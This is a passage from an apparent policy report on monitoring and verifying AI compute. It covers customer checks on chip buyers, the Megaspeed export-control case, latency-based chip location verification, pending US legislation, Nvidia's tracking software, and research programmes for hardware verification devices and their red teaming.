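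| Verifying | Customer details and technical data on how the hardware is running | Exporters, foundries and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers |
| Enforcing | Control over accounts and contracts | Overseas operators need a US licence to start supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Security matters to a monitoring body because a stolen model can run on chips that nobody is monitoring. Large providers already spend heavily on security because they would otherwise lose customers, but attackers still get in. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could set security requirements, as the US does for data centres that hold health or defence data.

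In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have providers keep the data and hand it over only when the law requires. They would reserve automatic reports for cases such as very large training runs. In the United States, the 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues recommended extending this to domestic customers above a high threshold, but the order lasted less than 15 months.

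Malaysia's disclosure rule will show officials both chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials can learn more by comparing the two figures than by looking at either alone. In the cold-store case, power use was too high for the declared number of chips, but it can also be too low. If a site imports 20,000 H100s and draws only enough power for 6,000, an inspector should ask where the other 14,000 are. They may be idle or waiting for installation, or they may have left the country.

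Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably also use data they already hold to distinguish training a large model from serving one, and to measure the compute used, without reading a customer's code. Providers need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test. "Confidential computing", in which protected hardware lets a customer prove one fact without revealing the rest, may eventually help with these checks.

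Conflicts of interest are sharpest in enforcement. A provider can suspend an account much faster than a court can issue an order, but several of the largest providers are partners of the developers they would have to police. Heim and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They also want the duties to apply to companies that use their own data centres, which could otherwise avoid them by calling their use "internal". Because these companies are their own providers, the public body has to do the checking itself.

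### What is known about Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre firm introduced earlier, shows both the value and the limits of private records. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They record contracts worth $13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware under US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Reuters found nothing in the approvals that identifies the end users or shows hardware reaching China.

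Corporate records link Megaspeed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In June 2024 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

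In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the firm on its internal "no sell" list. BIS officers then visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its head, Alice Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with Speedmatrix and Apex, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion. It did not say that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

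The claim that chips went to China is still an allegation. An investigation in October 2025 put the amount at around $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. That month Senator Tom Cotton wrote that Megaspeed might have used shell companies to move restricted technology. US officials had reportedly found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian site, according to Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025). Those chips could have been awaiting installation there or shipment elsewhere. Culper Research, a firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's purchases through Apex.

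US officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. No court has found this, and China denies it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025, while Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

Much of the trade may have been legal. Before November 2026 Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced chips abroad, so a huge contract between Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary does not by itself show smuggling. In the paperwork, a chip that stays in Malaysia and is rented to a Chinese company can look the same as one that a smuggler later ships to China.

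Nvidia's own review, in December 2025, found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Nvidia was assessing a major customer, and even an accurate count would not identify who was using the chips remotely. Officials can use a supplier's review as a lead, but they should repeat part of the count themselves.

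### A customer check, step by step

A know-your-customer check on a buyer or renter of AI chips has five steps: verifying the customer's identity, identifying the ultimate owner, establishing the amount of compute involved, establishing its purpose, and escalating any concerns. The Apex and Megaspeed cases illustrate the weak points in these checks.

The provider first confirms that the customer exists by checking its registration, address, directors and bank account. Apex would pass, since its founders incorporated it in Singapore in 2023 and it files audited accounts. A shell company can pass too, because its papers are genuine. Smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.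 The company then disappears. The provider can learn more by asking about the customer's staff, its premises and what it did before its first large order.

The provider finds the ultimate owner by tracing share ownership from each company to its parent. Apex's immediate parent and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A provider that checks only places of incorporation will find no link to China. The US rule avoids this mistake because it is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

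Checking a customer's shareholders can also miss others who influence it. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Even if that is true, an Alibaba subsidiary had a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. A lender with such a claim may influence a company without owning shares, so the provider should ask who finances the customer and who has a claim on the chips. Exporters have a reason to ask because the Bureau of Industry and Security rule covers indirect control as well as ownership.

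The amount of compute was easy to see in this case. The records that Reuters reviewed include an order for 440 Nvidia Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion and a deposit of $2.12 billion for another 615. Both work out at about $3.5 million per system, which suggests that each system was a whole rack rather than a single server. If each rack held 72 B200 chips, the order would compare with the BIS threshold as follows.

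- TPP of one rack: 72 × 36,000 = 2.592 million.
- TPP of the order: 440 × 2.592 million ≈ 1.14 billion.
- Multiple of the threshold: 1.14 billion ÷ 12 million ≈ 95.

Resellers make smaller amounts of computing power much harder to detect. Suppose a reseller rents 300 H100s from each of three providers and passes them all on to one customer. That customer has 900 chips, more than the 758 that cross the threshold at a single site, but each provider's records show only the reseller and 300 chips. Providers should therefore require resellers to check their own customers and report the names and amounts, so that the lead agency can add up each customer's total.

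The provider next asks what the computing power is for and compares the answer with how the customer uses the machines. Apex described its business in its audited accounts as "providing procurement activities". A company that buys on behalf of others cannot vouch for the purpose of the work, so the provider has to repeat the check on whoever will use the chips. The US rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so the provider should also expect some customers to claim that they are running one to gain the exemption.

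Finally, someone outside the sales department has to decide whether to question the customer further, refuse it or report it. A refusal should cover the whole corporate group. *The New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips, either from Nvidia or through third parties, for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. A chip maker's private list also does not bind other sellers, and Megaspeed bought hardware from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur.

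A refusal does not help the government either if nobody reports it, because the customer can go to a competitor. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another company. That is enough to power about 54,000 H100s, not counting cooling. If a landlord in that position does not have to notify anyone, an inspector may find the machines gone and no record of where they went. According to NextShark, Malaysia has since said that it will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies.

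Companies also need to know exactly what a listing forbids. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that BIS had omitted the footnote it normally uses to extend such bans to foreign-made products containing US technology. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS could have avoided the argument by stating this in the listing.

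### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Location verification depends on the speed of light, whereas a customer check depends on documents, which people can forge. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware, proving which chip is answering and that the answer is new. The server records how long the reply takes.

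No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and back, the greatest possible distance is about 150 kilometres for each millisecond of delay.

- A reply after 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 kilometres away.
- Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

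Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Congestion also adds delay. Both effects can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply therefore confirms that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. The method places the chip somewhere within a circle around the landmark, so timing from a server in Singapore could not show whether a chip was there or just across the border in Malaysia. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

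A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could use another device near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. A chip that is switched off or still in its box sends no reply. Even if a chip is in its approved location, a customer in Beijing may be using it remotely.

The equipment is cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the software update might cost less than a million dollars and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and the upper figure would pay for about 26 of the enforcement posts BIS has requested. A demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers, so a government may not have to buy its own.

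Handling the results is the larger burden. Suppose a system queries 100,000 chips every day and one in a thousand fails to respond for an innocent reason, such as maintenance. That would produce 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. BIS carries out only about 1,440 end-use checks a year, so staff would have to resolve nearly all of the alerts without leaving the office.

| Work | Who should do it | Reason |
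|---|---|---|
| Supply the list of valid chip keys | Chip maker | It knows the key built into each chip |
| Run the landmark servers | Lead agency or a contractor without chips to sell | The seller should not be the only judge of where its products are |
| Receive alerts | A duty desk at the lead agency | Analysts can repeat the query from another landmark and look for a pattern at one site |
| Question the operator | The investigator responsible for that company | An outage or an approved move may explain the silence |
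| Visit the site | An overseas officer and an engineer, with the host government's consent | Someone has to look for the chips and read their serial numbers |

A host government may object to landmark servers that only Washington controls. It could run its own and compare results, which would also show whether either side's servers were faulty.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and have since loosened it considerably. The original text, on the House China Select Committee's website, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would also have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was not at its stated location. According to the summary site PolicyRisk, the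 department could keep a record of each chip's location and end user.

The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 extends the deadline to a year and accepts other methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). A June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee (2026) lets the Commerce Department vary the method by region and company according to the risk of diversion. The possible methods also include statements by the companies (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The law's effect would therefore depend heavily on which method the department chose. If the department accepted a signed statement from a company like Megaspeed, it would learn little that it could not already request.

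The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had privately agreed that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia now requires some customers to install location software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

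Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location features could create openings for hackers. Nvidia has warned about the related idea of a "kill switch" that would let someone disable a chip remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Neither the delay method nor the Act needs such a switch. But any software that answers outside queries has to be secure, and an independent red team should attack it before a government relies on it.

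Opponents also fear that foreign buyers would distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. That risk is real but hard to measure, and it is smaller while Nvidia's products remain much better. Some critics said 180 days was too short because major design changes take two or three years. Supporters reply that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, so the work is mostly in software.

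Rehman, by contrast, criticises the bill as too weak, because its deadlines are long and it requires only "periodic" audits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about audits is sound, since an operator who knows when inspectors will arrive can bring the missing chips back for the day. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring random visits at short notice.

The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. Eastland cites people familiar with the talks who say that House and Senate leaders had already approved, so his was the last consent needed. The bill is set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 5 December both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had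 to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

### Nvidia's own monitoring

Nvidia announced its own controls before the vote. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first appearance before Congress, it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. It also promised physical inspections after delivery and a chief compliance officer, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia had reportedly already made the software a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, which gives companies preferred access to its chips.

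Customers install an open-source program on their servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program reads data from the hardware and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It can also cryptographically confirm the hardware's identity on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers can use the results to show BIS auditors where their chips are. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip.

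A chip maker can act faster than a legislature, and it can threaten to withhold products that a neocloud depends on. But the software covers only a little over 100,000 processors, perhaps a tenth of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Memphis site. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, how it will check locations during an audit or what will happen to a company that refuses. The compliance officer will report to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is also responsible for sales.

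A public body can still build on the programme. It should receive the raw location data at the same time as Nvidia, test a sample with its own landmark servers and have the right to be told about every customer that switches the software off. Otherwise, Nvidia could end the arrangement once Congress loses interest. Other chip makers would need an equivalent programme, or smugglers would prefer their products.

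### Paying insiders to report

An employee may know things that no invoice records, such as that a customer's office is empty or that racks left the building last week. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people for such information. Someone whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform. It would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also forbid employers to dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report violations.

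For a fine the size of the $252 million Applied Materials settlement, the reward would be about $25 million to $76 million, which should interest an engineer at a large manufacturer. An employee of a shell company with no money left would probably get nothing, because the reward is a share of the money collected. Congress could add a fixed payment for information that leads BIS to diverted hardware. Many of the best witnesses also work in Malaysia or Singapore, where American rules against retaliation may be hard to enforce.

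The 60-day deadline prevents BIS from setting aside a credible report indefinitely, but meeting it takes staff away from other cases. If the platform brought in 1,000 credible reports a year, each of about 150 investigators would receive nearly seven cases on top of the present 23. BIS could limit the load by classifying fewer reports as credible, so somebody outside the agency should review a sample of those it rejects.

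Fines would finance a fund to support the scheme, but the fund should pay only for rewards, not for BIS's own work. The Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse when the present Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

### Who audits the developers

Outside auditors can check developers regularly, without waiting for an insider to come forward. But a company that chooses its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

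The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill on the safety of powerful AI models, would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against a public standard. Developers would presumably pay these organisations, as companies pay their financial auditors, which would give the organisations a reason to please them. But the licensing authority could revoke the licence of an organisation that approved everything.

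Lori Trahan's revised outline, published on 19 November, would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revision also adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor would struggle to judge that work without knowing how much compute it used, but the changes Lau and colleagues describe do not include a duty to check compute reports.

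Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a different bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. This would let new evaluators start quickly, which is useful while few people can do the work. However, the government would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator was careless, and the developer would presumably pay the evaluator. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A false compute report would hardly meet that test, so the bill would need a separate clause on compute reporting, with its own penalty.

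The White House pledge of September 2026 gives the public the least control, because companies hire and pay their own auditors and can replace any they dislike. There is no licence for an official to revoke, and auditors review compute reports only if the company agrees.

A government that wants auditors to support compute monitoring could charge developers for the audits and assign the auditors itself, so that developers could not choose one likely to give a favourable opinion. The lead agency should be able to suspend or revoke an auditor's licence, subject to appeal.

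The law should also explicitly require auditors to check compute. An auditor who reads only the developer's files can confirm that the developer's report matches its records, but both may be wrong. Comparing the report with the provider's bills is a much better test. If a developer declares 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was billed for 20,000 chips for a month, as in the cold-store case, the auditor can ask what the rest of the chip time was for. Confidentiality terms may prevent the provider from releasing those bills, so the law must give the auditor a right to see them.

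## Research bodies that make the monitoring tools reliable

An auditor can compare a developer's report with a provider's bills, but companies wrote both documents. If the developer and the provider are the same company, or work together, both documents can be false and still match. Better evidence has to come from equipment that neither company can secretly alter, and engineers have not finished building most of this equipment.

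### What works today

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring computing power, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules. The ratings come from a review of published research, not from new tests. Some mechanisms are rated at two levels because a simple version is ready and a stronger one is not.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Provider billing records, power monitoring, trade-data analysis, on-site inspection, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls |
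| Near-term | Needs engineering but no new science | Know-your-customer checks, chip registries, location verification by software, limits on cluster size |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, a guard processor sealed in with the AI chip, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept only | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

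The ready tools mostly collect records or depend on powers that officials already have. Nearly all the mechanisms that rival countries would most need to check each other are at the third level. A high rating means only that somebody has built the tool, not that it works against a person trying to defeat it.

The strength a monitoring tool needs depends on the attacker's resources. A company avoiding a reporting duty will mostly attack software, for instance by changing a chip's firmware, and existing protections can make this harder. A well-funded criminal group could extract a chip's secrets by measuring its power draw. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can rewire individual chips, but probably not thousands of them, so Ansari considers a flaw planted during design or manufacturing the more serious threat. No device is likely to resist a state laboratory forever, so the proposed standard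 is that tampering should leave traces an inspector can find.

There is little time to build monitoring tools into chips. Ansari warns that an activity recorder would take years, and that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Once manufacturing is less concentrated, governments would find it harder to require one.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how the pieces could fit together. Their working paper for RAND, a US research institute, draws on the literature and 18 interviews with experts. It assumes that the owner of a large data centre declares what its chips did. An inspecting party must then establish four things:

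- the chips did the declared work;
- the declared work complied with the rules;
- the chips did no other work on a large scale;
- the owner has no other large collection of chips.

A cheat will attack whichever check is easiest to evade, so the weakest of the four sets the strength of the whole system.

The paper describes six layers of evidence, and each could in principle cover all four points. Three rely on equipment: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

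The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because a large project is hard to hide from its own staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's engineers, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Under the whistleblower programme Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would regularly meet employees in person. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that an engineer would notice if a declared training run differed from the real one. Staff may unintentionally reveal a violation in interviews, because several people have to tell the same false story. Intelligence agencies can work without the owner's consent, but other countries cannot easily check what they report.

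A government could defeat all three by giving the secret work to a small, closely watched group, and AI systems that do more of the engineering would make that group even smaller. People would still be useful as sources, because someone has to tamper with the chips or cables to defeat the technical layers, and that person can report it.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but some share equipment. Taps and sensors may both depend on a small computing facility that each side trusts, where the inspecting party analyses the evidence. A flaw in that facility would weaken both layers.

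### Evidence from inside the chip

A chip with "secure boot" starts only if an agreed authority has approved its basic software. That software could record which code and data each job used and sign the record with a secret key inside the chip. The inspecting party would receive a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. Confidential Computing would protect both sides' information during such checks. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

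This layer gives the most detailed view of a chip's work, but the chip's owner has every opportunity to attack it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Baker and colleagues also report that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

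Scale is another obstacle. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, co-hosted a workshop on 17 May 2026 where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed these techniques. It writes in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that current Confidential Computing is typically impractical for large-scale training or for running the biggest models.

Rival states would also have to trust the factories that make the chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect sabotage between a chip's design and its production and finds none sufficient alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and suggests that neutral authorities could carry them out.

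### Evidence from network cables

A tap reads data as it passes along a cable, so engineers can add one to an existing data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and produce evidence for monitoring.

1. The device calculates a hash of each piece of traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
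2. The inspecting party receives only the fingerprints. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting party picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure checking facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and reports whether it produces the same result.

A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, lets the owner see everything sent to the inspecting party, so neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. As in the inspectors' search for missing chips, a few thousand random checks are enough to catch an owner who misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is.

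A cheat could try to smuggle information past the device by varying the timing of messages or filling unused fields in their headers. The device rewrites those fields and evens out the timing. It cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the site also needs physical monitoring. The device also doesn't directly prevent a secret training run. It only stops the results from leaving through the cables, so a company that used a secret model entirely within the data centre could escape this check.

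Baker and colleagues discuss taps between the chips themselves, which would reveal more. The strongest versions require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips, because the connections are proprietary or share a package with the chip.

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers. A cheat could hide a message in that variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a June 2026 preprint, removes much of this difficulty for models in use by showing that modern software gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the checker knows certain details of how the original computation ran. Comparable work is still needed for training.

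Cryptography may eventually remove the need to repeat the computation. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced an answer without revealing the model. Anthropic tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that an ordinary processor could check a proof in 17 seconds. Creating a proof took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the prompt normally. A provider that had to prove one randomly chosen request in a thousand would therefore add about 7% to 10% to the chip time it spends processing prompts, which might be acceptable.

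Compatibility is the harder problem. FlashProve needs a model that calculates with whole numbers. None of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched that model's first choice of word at every position. Providers would therefore have to change how they run their models before they could offer exact proofs.

### Evidence from power and heat

Sensors outside the chips can measure their power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The inspecting party uses these readings to estimate the total work done and subtracts the owner's declared work. It also reruns random segments of the declared training on trusted machines, since an owner could otherwise invent a training run to account for the chips' time.

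The subtraction is difficult because inefficient use of the chips can look like hidden work, as in the cold-store case. To tell them apart, an engineer needs a good estimate of how fast an honest developer could have done the same job on the same machines. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with detecting data designed to fool a partial rerun.

The readings will always be less precise than records from inside a chip. But coarser readings also reveal fewer commercial secrets, which may make them easier for a rival country to accept. Researchers at the May workshop presented early work on classifying jobs by their power use without leaking those secrets.

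| Layer | Work still to do | Disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Recognise a disguised model or dataset; check that a finished chip matches its design; put secure designs into leading chips | Hardware security, chip design, cryptography |
| Network taps | Decide from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared job; build fast taps and a checking facility that both sides trust | Network and optical engineering, machine-learning systems, computer security |
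| Physical sensors | Predict the time and power an honest job needs; detect fabricated training records; make tamper-proof server enclosures | Electrical engineering, performance modelling, machine learning |

### Build, attack, adopt

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilots, then having the best available experts red-team the designs, and only then moving to manufacturing and adoption. The best red teamers and the chip makers have little time to spare, so it makes sense to approach them only when a design is ready for them. This order also limits the harm from mistakes, because a flaw found in a prototype takes a few months of redesign to fix, while one found after adoption may affect millions of machines.

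| Stage | Who does it | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Development and pilots | A small engineering team and a data-centre operator | The tool works alongside real jobs, with a known error rate and an acceptable slowdown |
| Red teaming | A security laboratory or intelligence agency with no part in the design | Every serious attack fails, leaves visible traces or costs more than it gains |
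| Adoption | Chip makers, server makers and data-centre operators | Inspectors can confirm that each installed device matches the tested design |

The second stage needs much better attackers than companies normally hire. Technology firms rarely offer outsiders more than $100,000 for finding even a critical hardware flaw, which is little compared with what a state could gain by keeping the flaw secret. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition run by the US standards institute, NIST, or tests by intelligence agencies. NIST has already held a workshop on hardware security with chip companies, universities and government agencies, including a session on the obstacles to adopting it.

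Following the order too strictly would also be a mistake. Chips take years to design, so a programme that contacts manufacturers only after the red team has finished could miss a generation of chips. One engineer from a chip maker should therefore review designs from the start. External taps and sensors can go through all three stages sooner, since data centres can add them to chips they already own.

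As an illustration, one tool might take five engineers a year to build and six attackers a year to test, followed by six months in which both teams work on repairs and a second test.

- Work: 5 + 6 + (11 × 0.5) = 16.5 person-years.
- Cost at the $485,000 per post that BIS has requested: about $8 million, excluding hardware.
- Cost for one tool in each of the three technical layers: about $24 million.

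That is around 5% of the $450 million BIS has requested for one year. Adoption would cost far more, especially if every chip needed its own device. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

### Where to put the work

No type of organisation is good at all of this.

| Host | Independence | Access to hardware | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | High, unless companies fund it | Often limited to rented machines | Suits open research, not classified attacks | Quick with ideas, slow with products |
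| National laboratory | Independent of companies but not of its government | Has its own large computers | Can handle classified work | Slow to hire and buy |
| Defence research agency | As for a national laboratory | Can pay chip makers to take part | Strong, which may put off foreign partners | Quick once it has approved a programme |
| Safety institute | Depends on companies' cooperation | Better access to models than to data centres | Can protect company secrets | Quick, but a minister can redirect it |
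| Non-profit | Depends on its donors | Usually has to borrow | Few staff with clearances | Quick |
| Start-up | Has a product to sell | Depends on customers and partners | Can protect commercial secrets | Usually the quickest |

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a US national laboratory should do the research on monitoring tools, and names Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification. A defence contract would bring in Nvidia's engineers. The project would need less secrecy than work on the models themselves, which would make it easier to cooperate with similar projects abroad.

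An American weapons laboratory is a sensible home for a red team, but a poor choice as the only designer. China would have good reason to distrust a sealed device from one, just as Washington would distrust a Chinese device. A third country could be a more neutral host, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed in September 2026 that Australia provide verification. Whoever builds the devices should publish the designs so both sides can examine them. Some test methods should stay secret, because a cheat who knows all the checks can prepare for them.

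Hardware access is a more practical problem. Nvidia has promised British universities and their partners $50 million of computing a year for five years, according to The News' *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. At $2 per chip-hour, that would keep about 2,850 chips running all year. But the computing is for other safety research. It will also come through cloud companies, and a researcher who rents a chip remotely cannot attach a tap to its cables. Lucid Computing, a start-up, offers researchers free space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their results, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee them any AI chips.

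It is probably best for start-ups and non-profits to build the monitoring tools, a national laboratory to try to defeat them, and a university to publish the results. The funder should pay the laboratory directly, because a builder that controls the laboratory's contract can steer it away from weak points.

### The field in 2026

The field is tiny. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on guard processors and similar devices. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms, not all of it for verification. The 2024 grants would pay for about eight of BIS's requested enforcement posts for a year, or half the illustrative budget for a single tool.

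More offers of support followed in 2026. The organisers of the May workshop announced quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving opened an incubator for people who want to found or join organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding a team to carry it out. These offers bring in people and ideas, but building a working device will require much larger and steadier funding.

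The Future of Life Institute initiated a smaller workshop in Berkeley in 2026, where about 40 people spent two days discussing what to build. They mostly agreed that the first product should combine devices added to existing data centres to collect evidence with a separate, closely guarded cluster to check it. They were short of specialists in network hardware, reprogrammable chips, optics, cryptography and security, and they also wanted company founders, managers, diplomats and veterans of arms control. They found essentially no community in China working on verification for a treaty. It may be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept tools that only Americans and Europeans have helped to design.

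Some groups are inviting criticism before they build anything. Cankaya published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* as a working draft through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and asked engineers and policy experts to point out its mistakes. This is an inexpensive way to find design flaws, but it cannot replace testing attacks on real equipment.

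Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps and software for repeating computations, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that someone has wiped a machine's memory.

In the other pilot, Lucid Computing is installing its tools on two servers with 16 H100s in total at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes tests of claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team will try to forge the chips' signed statements, falsify power readings, send traffic by hidden routes and physically tamper with the machines.

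The division of authority is the most useful part of this design. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid does not see it in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes. Lucid therefore cannot choose easy tests or hide a bad result. The project has 18 months and has not yet published any findings.

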